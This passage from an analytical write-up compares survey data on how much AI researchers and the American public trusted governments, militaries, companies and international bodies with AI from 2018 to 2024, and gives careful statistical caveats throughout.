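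The scores for individual actors suggest that researchers who studied in China trust particular actors more, rather than being more trusting in general or using the top of the rating scale more freely. Their ratings were higher than those of US-educated researchers by an average of 0.36 across all 21 actors, the same as in the regression. The average difference was 0.88 for the five Chinese actors and 0.41 for the seven Western companies, but only 0.04 for the other nine bodies, which include the UN, the EU, scientific organizations and the US government. A general habit of giving high ratings should have raised the scores of those nine as well.

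The survey also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues, again on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers educated in Europe gave their highest rating, 2.81, to preventing AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties. Those educated in China gave it their lowest, 2.10. Less worry about surveillance would fit with greater trust in the Chinese state and Chinese companies, but the article does not report whether the same individuals held both views.

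### Asia, Europe and North America

Researchers educated in Asia gave the Chinese government a mean rating of 0.61, compared with 0.25 from those educated in Europe and 0.17 from those educated in North America. The Asian mean is higher because it includes researchers educated in China. Without them, the remaining 23 ratings from Asia average about 0.2. Ratings of the companies follow the same pattern.

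| Actor | US | Europe | Asia outside China (approximate) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.30 |
| Tencent | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 1.59 |
| Alibaba | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 1.31 |
| Baidu | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

Researchers who had studied elsewhere in Asia distrusted Chinese institutions about as much as Americans and Europeans did. The low overall scores for these institutions depend partly on who was in the sample. If half the raters had held first degrees from China and had answered like the 14 who did, the Chinese government would have scored about 0.78 instead of 0.38. That is still below the US government's score, which would have stayed near 0.96.

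Researchers educated in Asia gave the European Union a trust score of 2.15, higher than the 1.96 from those educated in Europe and the 1.68 from those educated in North America. The gap between Asia and North America is 2.4 standard errors, which would be suggestive for a single planned comparison but is weak evidence when the table allows dozens of comparisons. The gap between Europe and North America could easily be due to chance.

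Researchers educated in Europe rated their home governments 1.64, and those educated in North America rated theirs 1.17, a gap of 2.2 standard errors. The two groups were rating different governments, so the gap may reflect the governments as much as the people rating them. It is also unclear which governments the 24 North America-educated researchers were rating. The survey asked this question of people who did not report working in the United States. That included people who had skipped the question about location, who saw "the country where you do research" instead of a country's name. Some of the 24 may therefore have been Americans working in the United States and rating the US government.

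A cleaner comparison uses the 55 researchers who reported working in the United States. They rated the US government 1.11, while the other 58 raters gave it about 0.78, so researchers seem to trust the US government more if they work in the country. US-based researchers rated their own military 0.73, close to the 0.83 that researchers elsewhere gave theirs, so both groups distrusted their militaries.

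### Universities and companies

Academics gave OpenAI an average trust rating of 1.55, and industry researchers gave it 1.21. The industry figure comes from only 19 ratings, and the gap of 0.34 has a standard error of 0.20, so it could be due to chance.

Scientific organizations show a more striking difference, 2.17 among academics and 1.77 in industry. That gap is 2.9 standard errors wide, with a p-value of about 0.004. If this had been the only comparison anyone planned to make, it would be strong evidence that industry researchers trust scientific bodies less. But the appendix makes the same comparison for all 21 actors, and a reader who scans the list for the widest gap relative to its error will find this one. Suppose that employer made no difference to trust in any of them. Treating the comparisons as independent, the chance of at least one gap this extreme would be

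1 − (1 − 0.004)²¹ ≈ 0.08

or about one in twelve. Holm's method would require the smallest of the 21 p-values to fall below 0.05 / 21, or 0.0024, and 0.004 does not.

Trust in some actors may still differ between academic and industry researchers. Three other gaps exceed two standard errors. Academics gave higher scores to Amazon (0.92 against 0.63) and Apple (1.18 against 0.87), and industry researchers gave a higher score to the US military (1.00 against 0.54). Chance alone would produce about one gap this large in 21 comparisons. The four gaps together suggest that at least one is real, but not which, and no simple explanation fits all four. The regression on overall trust would miss such differences, because higher trust in one actor cancels out lower trust in another.

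Researchers in industry did not trust technology companies in general more than academics did. They gave the seven Western firms an average rating of about 1.1, compared with 1.2 from academics. The 2019 answers therefore don't show the split reported in the Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, where university experts were much more likely than industry experts to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly.

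### What held in every group

The appendix breaks the ratings down for eight overlapping groups: researchers educated in the United States, China, Europe, North America and Asia; those in academia and in industry; and those working in the United States. Scientific organizations and the CERN-like research organization ranked among the top four actors in all eight groups. Their lowest scores in any group were 1.77 and 1.89, respectively. The EU ranked in the top five in every group.

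The UN and the Partnership on AI ranked slightly less consistently. They were in the top five in six of the groups, but Microsoft ranked above the Partnership among researchers educated in China, and three companies ranked above the UN among those educated in Asia. Each group supplied few ratings, so these differences in order may be noise.

Distrust of militaries was just as widespread. The military of the respondent's own country scored between 0.80 and 0.97 in every group that rated it. Facebook was the lowest-rated Western company in six groups, and Amazon was slightly lower in the other two.

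Chinese institutions ranked lowest overall, but researchers educated in China trusted the US military least. They also trusted the Chinese government more than the US government, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Researchers working in China

Most of the China-educated researchers in the survey had probably left China, and people who leave may see its institutions differently from people who stay. The survey has almost no evidence on those who stayed, with only ten ratings of the two militaries from researchers working in China. The published averages imply that the six ratings of the Chinese military had a mean of about 1.2 and the four of the US military had a mean close to 0. Ten ratings are too few to support any conclusion about AI researchers in China.

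No survey appears to have asked researchers in China which institutions they trust with AI. The closest substitute in size is a 2024 survey by University College London, which *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes as probably the largest of AI researchers so far. Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country they worked in, 8%, or about 300 people, named China. All of them had published in English and took the survey in English. The survey asked who should be responsible for the safe use of AI, and researchers and the public disagreed, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). But responsibility is different from trust, since someone might want companies held responsible because they distrust them. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers' biggest worries by gender, sector and outlook,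 but not by country.

Two Chinese research centers, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and CAIEG, which studies AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran an anonymous online survey of 566 people in China in spring 2023. The survey asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Their report, *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), found that 46% of respondents who worked on large models opposed a pause. But 81% of the respondents who worked on large models wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services, as did 93% of other AI and machine learning professionals. These answers show support for rules, but the question didn't specify who would write or enforce them, so the answers can't show trust in the Chinese government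 or anyone else.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked more directly about the state. They questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. Most were not AI researchers, though some may become researchers or officials. Support for regulation is also a poor measure of trust. Corvino and Li cite a poll in which a similar share of American adults, 82%, favored government regulation of AI.

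The students' answers may not have been candid either. Corvino and Li warn that fear of the security services can lead people in authoritarian states to give acceptable answers, and their respondents had to submit WeChat IDs to get paid. Still, some students expressed a politically awkward view: 27% chose surveillance or loss of privacy as the AI risk that concerned them most, more than chose any other risk. By contrast, the China-educated researchers in 2019 rated surveillance the least important of 13 issues, but the questions and the people differed too much for a direct comparison.

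Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries and found that experts in each had expressed concern about AI systems escaping human control. These were prominent people choosing what to say in public, mostly about dangers, so their statements don't show which institutions ordinary researchers in China would trust to deal with those dangers.

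## How did researchers' trust compare with the American public's?

American adults trusted the US military with AI far more than researchers did, and the United Nations far less. On the scale from 0 to 3, the public gave the military 1.56, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. The public gave the UN 1.06, and those researchers gave it 1.77. The two groups were much closer on the US government and the large American technology companies.

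### The 2018 public survey

The polling company YouGov ran the 2018 public survey online between 6 and 14 June. To make its sample resemble the US population, YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its standing panel and kept the 2,000 whose gender, age, race and education best matched those of a sample from a large census survey. It then weighted the answers to correct the remaining imbalances, including in how people had voted in the 2016 presidential election (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

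Respondents first read a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, such as translating languages or blocking spam. They then reported how much confidence they had in each institution "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". A separate question covered their confidence in each institution to manage the development and use of AI in the public's best interests.

The questionnaire published by GovAI lists 15 bodies under the "develop" question and 13 under the "manage" question, and each person rated five chosen at random from each list. The lists differed because some bodies seemed to suit only one question. The military, the intelligence agencies and university researchers appeared only under "develop", while the UN, scientific organizations and the Partnership on AI appeared only under "manage". Technology companies and research organizations such as CERN appeared under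 both. Each body received roughly 600 to 830 ratings per question, about six times as many as a typical body in the 2019 researcher survey, so the public's scores have standard errors of only 0.03 or 0.04.

### How far the questions match

| | 2018 public survey | 2019 researcher survey |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents rated | Confidence | Trust |
| Task | Develop AI, or manage its development and use | Shape the development and use of advanced AI |
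| Power of the organization | Not specified | Respondents assumed it could strongly shape AI |
| Standard | Best interests of the public | Best interests of the public |
| Scale | 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal) | 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal) |

The assumption about power is probably the most important difference. An American who thought the UN was well-meaning but ineffective could reasonably have reported no confidence in it to manage AI, whereas researchers were supposed to set such doubts aside. Many Americans consider the military competent, which may have raised their confidence in it. The wording could therefore have widened the gaps between the two groups on both institutions. No respondents in either survey answered both versions of the question, so the size of this effect is unknown.

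The split between developing and managing AI matters less. Seven items appeared under both public questions, and they scored on average about 0.1 higher for developing AI than for managing it. If the public had also been asked about trust in the military to manage AI, and the score had been lower by the same amount, it would have been about 1.46, still twice the score US-based researchers gave.

Two items differed more between the groups than they appear to. The public rated research organizations, with CERN as the example, while researchers rated a hypothetical AI version of CERN. The public also rated "a non-profit AI research organization", with OpenAI as the example, and gave it 1.44. Researchers rated OpenAI by name, after it had announced its capped-profit structure, and gave it 1.50, so the two scores are weak evidence of whether the groups agreed on OpenAI.

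### The largest gaps

The next table uses the detailed scores in the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' article. The public's score for the military comes from the question about developing AI, and its other scores come from the question about managing AI. The last two columns compare the public with US-based researchers, using the same approximate formula as before.

| Actor | US public | All researchers | US-based researchers | Difference | 95% interval |
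|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.56 | n/a | 0.73 | −0.83 | −1.04 to −0.62 |
| US government | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.11 | +0.06 | −0.17 to 0.29 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.35 | 1.89 | 1.86 | +0.51 | 0.32 to 0.70 |
| Research organization (CERN as example or model) | 1.27 | 2.08 | 1.96 | +0.69 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| United Nations | 1.06 | 1.74 | 1.77 | +0.71 | 0.51 to 0.91 |
| Scientific organizations (e.g. AAAI) | 1.35 | 2.12 | 2.09 | +0.74 | 0.54 to 0.94 |

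Sampling noise cannot explain any of these gaps except the one for the US government, where there may be no gap at all.

The gaps might reflect nationality rather than profession, because the researchers worked in several parts of the world while the public sample was American. Restricting the comparison to researchers who work in the United States partly tests this and changes little. Their scores for the UN, scientific organizations and the Partnership on AI are all within 0.03 of the whole sample's. They trusted the US government more than researchers elsewhere did, so the restriction changes that score more.

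Many researchers who work in the United States grew up elsewhere, so a stricter comparison with the public includes only those whose first degree is American. They gave the US military a trust score of 0.92, the UN 1.73 and scientific organizations 1.92. Each score still differs from the public's by more than half a point. Only 17 to 23 people rated each institution, so the true gaps could be much smaller or larger, but the 95% interval for each gap excludes zero. Nationality is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the differences.

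Americans trusted university researchers more than the UN, giving them a score of 1.56, level with the military. University researchers were also the only group in which a majority of Americans (50.2%) had at least a fair amount of confidence. The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers did not ask about universities, where most of its respondents worked. If it had, machine learning researchers and the public might have clearly agreed on universities as well as on the US government.

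Americans also disagreed with one another more than researchers did. Calculated from the answers GovAI published, the standard deviation of ratings for scientific organizations was about 0.9 among the public and 0.6 among researchers. Among Americans, 17% had a great deal of confidence in the military and 14% had none. Averaging such divided answers produces scores near the middle of the scale, which is one reason the public's average scores varied less between institutions than the researchers' did.

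Filling in values for "I don't know" answers also slightly narrowed the differences among the public's scores. Without those values, the public's score for the military rises from 1.56 to 1.59 and its score for the UN falls from 1.06 to 1.04. Its score for scientific organizations rises from 1.35 to 1.39, which slightly narrows the gap with researchers. None of these changes affects the overall comparison.

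### Technology companies

In the article's main chart, "Tech companies" score 0.98 among researchers and 1.33 among the public. These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that researchers trust the industry much less than ordinary Americans do.

The researchers' figure for tech companies is an average of 1,171 ratings of ten individual companies. Almost a third of those ratings were of Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, which scored very low. The public was asked about "tech companies" as a general category, and about no Chinese companies. Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans trusted the general category more than any of the individual firms they were asked about. On managing AI, for example, "tech companies" scored 1.33, while the highest-scoring firms, Microsoft and Amazon, scored 1.24.

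Both groups rated five companies by name, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Company | All researchers | US-based researchers | Public, develop | Public, manage | Public, combined figure in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
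| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Simple average | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 1.13 |

The last column appears to contain an error. Zhang and colleagues describe the combined figures as averages of the public's answers to the two questions, but the combined figures for Apple, Amazon and Facebook are lower than both of the numbers being averaged, which is impossible. Averaging the two detailed columns gives the five companies a mean of 1.20, not 1.13.

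The answer shares in GovAI's questionnaire support the higher number. The averages calculated from them are 1.23 for developing AI and 1.16 for managing it, excluding people who said they did not know. The mismatch was already in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, and the journal version repeats it without explanation. It affects only scores that combine several items, so it does not change the public's scores for the military, the UN and scientific organizations.

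The apparent gap of 0.35 between researchers and the public therefore shrinks to 0.14 with the detailed scores, or 0.07 with the chart's figures. US-based researchers and American adults had about the same average trust in these five companies, with a gap of only 0.08 or 0.01, which could easily be due to chance.

Although the averages were similar, the two groups disagreed somewhat about particular firms. The American public gave Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon nearly the same scores for managing AI, all between 1.20 and 1.24. US-based researchers' scores for these firms differed by as much as 0.62, with Microsoft highest and Amazon lowest. Researchers trusted Amazon less than the public did, both to develop and to manage AI. They trusted Microsoft more than the public did to manage AI, but the difference for developing AI was small enough to be due to chance.

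Both groups trusted Facebook least among the American companies, and researchers trusted it even less than the public did. The public survey took place about two months after Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But Zhang and Dafoe had already found much lower confidence in Facebook than in other actors in a pilot survey in July 2017, eight months before the scandal broke. The pilot surveyed members of the public recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers may have formed their opinions differently, but the pilot weakens the case for treating Cambridge Analytica as the main cause of Facebook's low score in 2019.

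### Why did the public trust the military more?

Zhang and colleagues suggest in a footnote that Americans trusted the military with AI because they trusted it in general. The evidence comes from *Trust and Distrust in America* (Rainie, Keeter and Perrin, 2019), a Pew survey of 10,618 US adults in November and December 2018. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence was 83% for both the military and scientists.

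Pew Research Center's (2019) survey is a good comparison because its question was nearly the same as the 2018 public survey's. Pew asked how much confidence people had in each group "to act in the best interests of the public", with four answers from "a great deal" to none. The 2018 survey in effect added AI to that question. The results were also in a similar order. The military and scientists did best in Pew's survey, as the military and university researchers did in the 2018 survey. Elected officials did badly in Pew's survey, with 37% expressing confidence, and the federal government did badly in the 2018 survey, with 27%.

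General confidence cannot be the whole explanation, though. Only 49% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to develop AI, compared with 83% for the military in general in Pew's survey. Part of this gap arises because Pew did not offer an "I don't know" option. Without those answers, the AI figure rises to 56%, which is still 27 points lower. Many Americans who trusted the military in general evidently had doubts about its work on AI.

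The public also did not trust all security institutions equally. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency scored between 1.21 and 1.28 for developing AI. NATO, a military alliance that includes the United States, scored 1.17, much closer to the UN than to the US military. Americans seem to have particularly trusted their own armed forces.

The 2019 survey did not ask researchers about the military in general, so the low score they gave it may reflect distrust of the institution or only of its use of AI. They opposed autonomous weapons much more strongly than logistics work, which suggests that how the military would use AI mattered to them.

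Low trust in the military also does not necessarily mean refusing to work with it. In 2019 CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry about projects funded by the Department of Defense. 38% felt positive about working with the military, 39% were neutral and 24% felt negative. The sample was small and came entirely from industry, and people can accept a contract from an organization they only partly trust. Even so, the result is a reason not to read the researchers' score of 0.73 as a sign that AI specialists as a whole were hostile to the military.

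### Knowledge, education and politics

Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the public's lower scores for scientific organizations. About a fifth of Americans answered "I don't know" for these organizations, and many of those who gave a rating had probably just learned what AAAI was from a description that appeared when they moved the mouse over its name. People who know little about an organization may choose a cautious answer near the middle of the scale, and the public's score of 1.35 is consistent with that.

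The same explanation does not work for the UN, because only 13% of Americans said they did not know how much confidence to have in it, about the same share as for the military. Another 32% had no confidence in it at all. International organizations as a category scored almost as low, at 1.10.

Education is a weaker explanation. Rainie and colleagues found that better-educated Americans were more likely to trust other people, and that people who trusted others tended to have more confidence in institutions. Since most of the researchers had or were working toward doctorates, this would help explain their high scores for the UN and scientific organizations. But it would also lead us to expect them to score the military higher than the public did, and they scored it much lower. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI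 and concluded that the effects of traits such as education varied with the social setting and the type of AI.

Enthusiasm for AI does not explain the pattern either. If researchers thought better of everyone involved in AI because they had chosen to work on it, the military's score should have been higher along with the others. Zhang and Dafoe found that, among the public, trust in companies, international bodies or the US government did not predict support for developing AI.

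Political leanings would better explain the direction of the gaps. Rainie and colleagues found that Republicans had more confidence than Democrats in the military, while Democrats had more confidence in scientists and professors. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) also reports that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party. If researchers leaned toward the Democrats, or toward similar parties abroad, they would probably rate the military lower and scientific bodies higher than the public did. However, Zhang and colleagues published no information about their respondents' politics, so there is no direct evidence that party loyalties caused the gaps.

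Party differences would also have to be implausibly large to explain the military gap alone. Suppose that half of the public shared the researchers' politics and rated the military as US-based researchers did, at 0.73. For the public as a whole to average 1.56, the other half would need to average

2 × 1.56 − 0.73 = 2.39

which is well above "a fair amount" of confidence. Pew's results point the same way. With 83% of all adults expressing confidence in the military, at least 66% of any group that made up half the population must have done so. Politics may have contributed to the gap, but something about researchers' work, training or professional circle probably did too.

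Existing data could help separate these explanations. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) state in *Appendix A* that they have released the individual answers to the public survey, unlike the researchers' answers. The 2,000 respondents included 146 people with an undergraduate degree in computer science or engineering, about 47 of whom should have been randomly assigned to rate the military. Their average would have a standard error of about 0.14, small enough to detect a gap as large as the one between researchers and the public. If these graduates' average was close to the public's 1.56, technical training by itself would be an unlikely cause of researchers' distrust. An average close to the researchers' 0.73 would suggest that the distrust extends well beyond people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML.

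## Has researchers' trust shifted since 2019?

No known survey has repeated the 2019 trust question, so it is unknown whether the ranking has changed. Later surveys asked AI researchers related questions, such as how much confidence they had in companies or who should manage AI's risks. Most of the answers fit the 2019 pattern, with international bodies ahead of companies. But these surveys asked different questions of different people, so they cannot show whether trust rose or fell. Their most recent answers date from October 2024.

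### What would a true repeat need?

A true repeat would need the same question, the same 21 actors, and authors from the same two conferences. Small changes in wording matter. In the 2018 public survey, Americans scored the same bodies about 0.1 higher for developing AI than for managing it, so switching from one verb to the other could produce a change of about 0.1 even if nobody had changed their mind.

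The same question could mean something different to researchers now, because it did not define "advanced AI" and respondents answered it three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several of the rated institutions have also changed since the survey, so a lower score might reflect those changes rather than a shift in researchers' attitudes.

Even a perfect repeat would detect only fairly large changes. A typical 2019 score has a standard error of 0.07. If a new survey of the same size had the same error, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of

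√(0.07² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.10

An actor's score would have to move by about 0.2 before the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Even with unlimited new ratings, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.14, because the error in the 2019 scores is fixed. With 21 actors to compare, chance alone would produce about one "significant" change.

The mix of people who publish at the conferences also changes. Of the 115 researchers who rated the Chinese government in 2019, 14 (12%) had first degrees from China, and they trusted it far more than the others did. If that share rose to 32% and each group answered as it did in 2019, the Chinese government's score would rise from 0.38 to about 0.59, a statistically significant increase, even though no individual had become more trusting. Weighting the new answers to match the 2019 mix of backgrounds would correct for this, as long as both surveys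 recorded the same characteristics.

Asking the same people again would avoid the problem. Only the original team could do this, because it never released the individual answers. The team would also have to ask each person about the same five or so actors as before.

The main drawback is that few people would probably reply. When the team contacted people who had taken the 2016 survey, 84 of 352 (24%) responded. The same rate among the 2019 respondents would give about 26 pairs of old and new ratings for each actor. The standard error of the average change would be

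*s* × √(2(1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings, *ρ* is the correlation between a person's old and new ratings of an actor, and *n* is the number of pairs. With *s* = 0.8, *n* = 26 and a fairly strong correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.14, worse than the 0.10 from a fresh sample. The best design would therefore include both groups, with new respondents for precision and returning ones to show whether individuals had changed their minds.

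### Later surveys of conference authors

In May 2024, GovAI surveyed a similar group on a different subject. It asked 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences whether they thought AI systems could ever have experiences of their own, such as pleasure or pain. The results appear in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author, Noemi Dreksler, also co-wrote the 2021 article on trust.

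In the question closest to trust, respondents rated how important different groups' opinions would be in determining whether an AI system had such experiences. They rated the opinions of technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and AI ethics researchers as most important. This fits the high trust in scientific organizations in 2019, although that earlier question was about groups' intentions rather than their knowledge.

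The same survey shows why support for government action is a poor measure of trust. Researchers split almost evenly on whether governments should immediately regulate AI systems with subjective experience, with 41% in favor and 40% against. But 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them. Many of those who opposed immediate regulation must therefore have objected to the timing rather than to regulation itself.

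The largest surveys of conference authors in this period focused on forecasts. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues had further rounds in 2022 and 2023, neither of which appears to have asked about trust in institutions. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the 2023 round asked 2,778 researchers for predictions, including the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and they criticize this approach for hiding how uncertain and divided researchers are. They also observe that most earlier surveys of AI researchers asked for predictions, which helps explain why nobody has followed up the 2019 trust question.

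### A similar trust question in 2020

CSET asked the question closest to the 2019 one only months later, in a survey about work for the US Department of Defense. It emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies between March and May 2020. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 75 of the 160 respondents also rated their trust in eight organizations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". The scale ran from 0 to 3, with almost the same labels as in 2019.

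Aiken and colleagues considered researchers' levels of trust similar to those in the 2019 researcher survey. More than 75% of respondents had at least a fair amount of trust in academia and in their own employer. Fewer than half had that much trust in US technology companies, the US government or the US military. The European Union and intergovernmental organizations ranked above all three, and the Chinese government ranked last.

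This supports the 2019 ranking, because most of the 2019 respondents were academics and CSET recruited only people in industry. But the two surveys were too close together to be much use for measuring change. Each score would also have a standard error of about 0.09, given 75 raters and ratings that varied as much as Google's did in 2019. A survey about defense work might attract people with strong opinions about the military, but the response rate hardly changed when CSET tested invitations that did not mention defense or security.

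Most respondents worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, yet they trusted their own employer much more than US technology companies in general. This difference also makes later surveys harder to interpret, because industry experts asked about "US companies" may be thinking of their own employer, its competitors or both.

### Confidence in companies and government

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked a larger and broader group of experts about their confidence in US institutions (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). It surveyed 1,013 US residents online between 14 August and 31 October. All had been authors or presenters at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research.

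The Pew Research Center (2025) reported that more than half of the experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in either companies or the government. Experts at universities were less confident than those at companies, especially about companies.

| Little or no confidence in | All experts | At universities | At companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 60% | 39% |
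| US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 56% | 48% |

Although the experts in the same survey had low confidence in institutions, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and only 15% felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life.

These percentages cannot be compared directly with the mean scores from 2019. Suppose Pew's experts had used the 2019 scale, with 0 and 1 standing for little or no confidence. If 55% gave one of those two answers, the lowest possible mean would be

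0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 2 = 0.90

and the highest would be

0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 = 1.90

In 2019, US-based researchers gave five large American companies an average trust score of 1.12, which lies within this range. A result of 55% in 2024 is therefore consistent with a fall of up to 0.22 points, a rise of up to 0.78 points, or no change.

Converting the 2019 mean into a percentage with low trust doesn't settle the question either. US-based researchers gave the US government a mean trust score of 1.11 in 2019, which is possible if anywhere from about 45% to 94% of them had low trust in it. Pew's figure of 53% is near the bottom of this range, so trust may have improved or may have become slightly worse.

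Differences in wording also complicate the comparison. Pew's question about the government included the word "effectively", which concerns competence, but the 2019 question told respondents to assume competence. An expert who thought officials well-meaning but short of staff or legal powers could have rated the government highly in 2019 and still reported little confidence to Pew. "Responsibly" is closer to the 2019 idea of trust, though a company can be careful with AI and still put its shareholders ahead of the public.

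The nearest thing to a sign of change is the gap between academics' and industry researchers' trust in companies. In 2019, academics trusted Western companies slightly more than industry researchers did. By 2024, academics were 21 percentage points more likely than company experts to have low confidence in companies. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, that gap is about half a standard deviation, or 0.4 points on the 2019 scale, in the opposite direction from the 2019 gap. Academics may have lost trust in companies since 2019, or people at companies may have gained it.

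A difference between the samples could also explain this reversal. The 2019 survey mostly left out social scientists and specialists in AI ethics, while Pew included conferences in both fields. People who study AI's harms, many of whom work at universities, may trust companies less than people who design algorithms do. Pew could test this by comparing academics from technical conferences with the rest. McClain and colleagues left the expert answers unweighted because no reliable figures exist for the makeup of the expert population, and they warn that the results represent only the people who responded.

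In an earlier survey, 56% of 216 computer science professors at leading US universities thought that AI companies' leaders were somewhat or extremely disingenuous in calling for regulation, according to Axios' *Expert survey* (2023). The news site Axios, the research firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University ran the survey from 25 to 30 October 2023. Some critics argued at the time that the largest companies wanted regulation to shut out smaller rivals.

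Zhang and colleagues counted honesty as part of trust, so this question is closer to the 2019 idea than Pew's question about effective regulation is. But it covered executives' sincerity on only one issue, and the headline, "Don't trust tech CEOs on AI", was broader than that. The professors were also not a sample of AI researchers, since computer science includes many other fields.

### Who should be in charge?

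Of the later surveys that touched on institutions, one from October 2023 had the most similar respondents to the 2019 survey. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, contacted recent authors at NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference. They asked who should manage most of the risks from advanced AI and offered three answers:

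- the companies developing AI
- national governments
- international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and non-governmental organizations

More than half of the 118 researchers who finished the survey chose the international option, as did more than half of a comparison group of 396 registered US voters. About 15% of the researchers and 26% of the voters chose companies, so at most about 35% of researchers and 24% of voters chose national governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the international option's share a plurality in one passage, although more than half is a majority. With only 118 researchers, the sampling error is about 9 percentage points in either direction, so it is less certain that a majority of all such authors would choose the international option.

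The result is consistent with the 2019 ranking, but a forced choice can fail to show a general loss of trust. A researcher who would have rated international bodies 2 and companies 1 in 2019 would still have chosen international bodies in 2023 if both ratings had fallen by a point. People also have reasons other than trust for preferring an institution. Someone could trust their own government completely and still believe that only a treaty would restrain other countries.

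The survey's design may also have influenced the choice. Before answering, respondents judged the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms, including a few companies gaining extreme influence over the economy or the government, and a military conflict between the United States and China. Thinking about these harms could have made companies and national governments look worse. The third option also combined treaties with non-governmental organizations, so its share may include people who wanted scientific societies or charities to take the lead.

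Another survey of computer science professors, run by the same three partners as the October 2023 one, had different results. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reported answers from 213 professors at leading US universities, collected between 14 July and 6 August 2023.

| Preferred regulator of AI | Share of professors |
|---|---|
| New federal agency | 37% |
| Global organization or treaty | 22% |
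| Congress | 16% |
| White House | 4% |
| Private sector | 3% |

57% of the professors chose one of the three American government options, far more than chose the global one. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed between August and October. All the professors worked in the United States, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited researchers worldwide. Regulation is also narrower than managing risks, and people associate it with governments. Support for companies was low in both surveys, but the preference for national or international control depended on who answered and how the question was asked.

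Both publications described these preferences as "trust". Axios reported that only a handful of experts trusted the private sector to regulate itself, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that few people trusted technology companies to manage the risks. But a professor who wanted a federal agency might still have trusted Microsoft or Google a fair amount.

The summer 2023 survey did include a result about trust in individuals. Joe Biden, then the US president, came first with 9% of the professors, slightly ahead of several technology executives. Mark Zuckerberg received 2% and Donald Trump 1%. Differences of a few points mean little when even the leader has only 9%, so Zuckerberg's low figure is at most a weak parallel to Facebook's low score in 2019.

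### Responsibility and industry's influence

People often want an institution to take responsibility even when they don't trust it. In CSET's 2020 survey, 62 professionals answered a question about who should be responsible for mitigating the negative consequences of new AI technologies. Nearly all said national governments should be, and 91% said companies should be. Yet only a minority of those who rated their trust in the US government and US technology companies trusted them at least a fair amount. Respondents may have assigned responsibility to whoever had the power to cause or prevent harm.

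The same caution applies to the University College London survey from summer 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. People who trust companies could agree as readily as people who don't, if they think good companies accept responsibility.

A majority of the survey's respondents also agreed that technology companies play too big a role in setting research priorities. This is closer to distrust, because respondents are objecting to companies' power. But a researcher could trust Google to use AI well and still worry that commercial interests crowd out research with no obvious product. Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, the result also cannot show whether this concern has grown.

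Few researchers mentioned companies or power when asked for their greatest worry about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues assigned each of the 3,718 written answers to up to three categories.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Problems with regulation | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Profit-driven development | 3.2% |
| Irresponsible developers or users | 3.0% |
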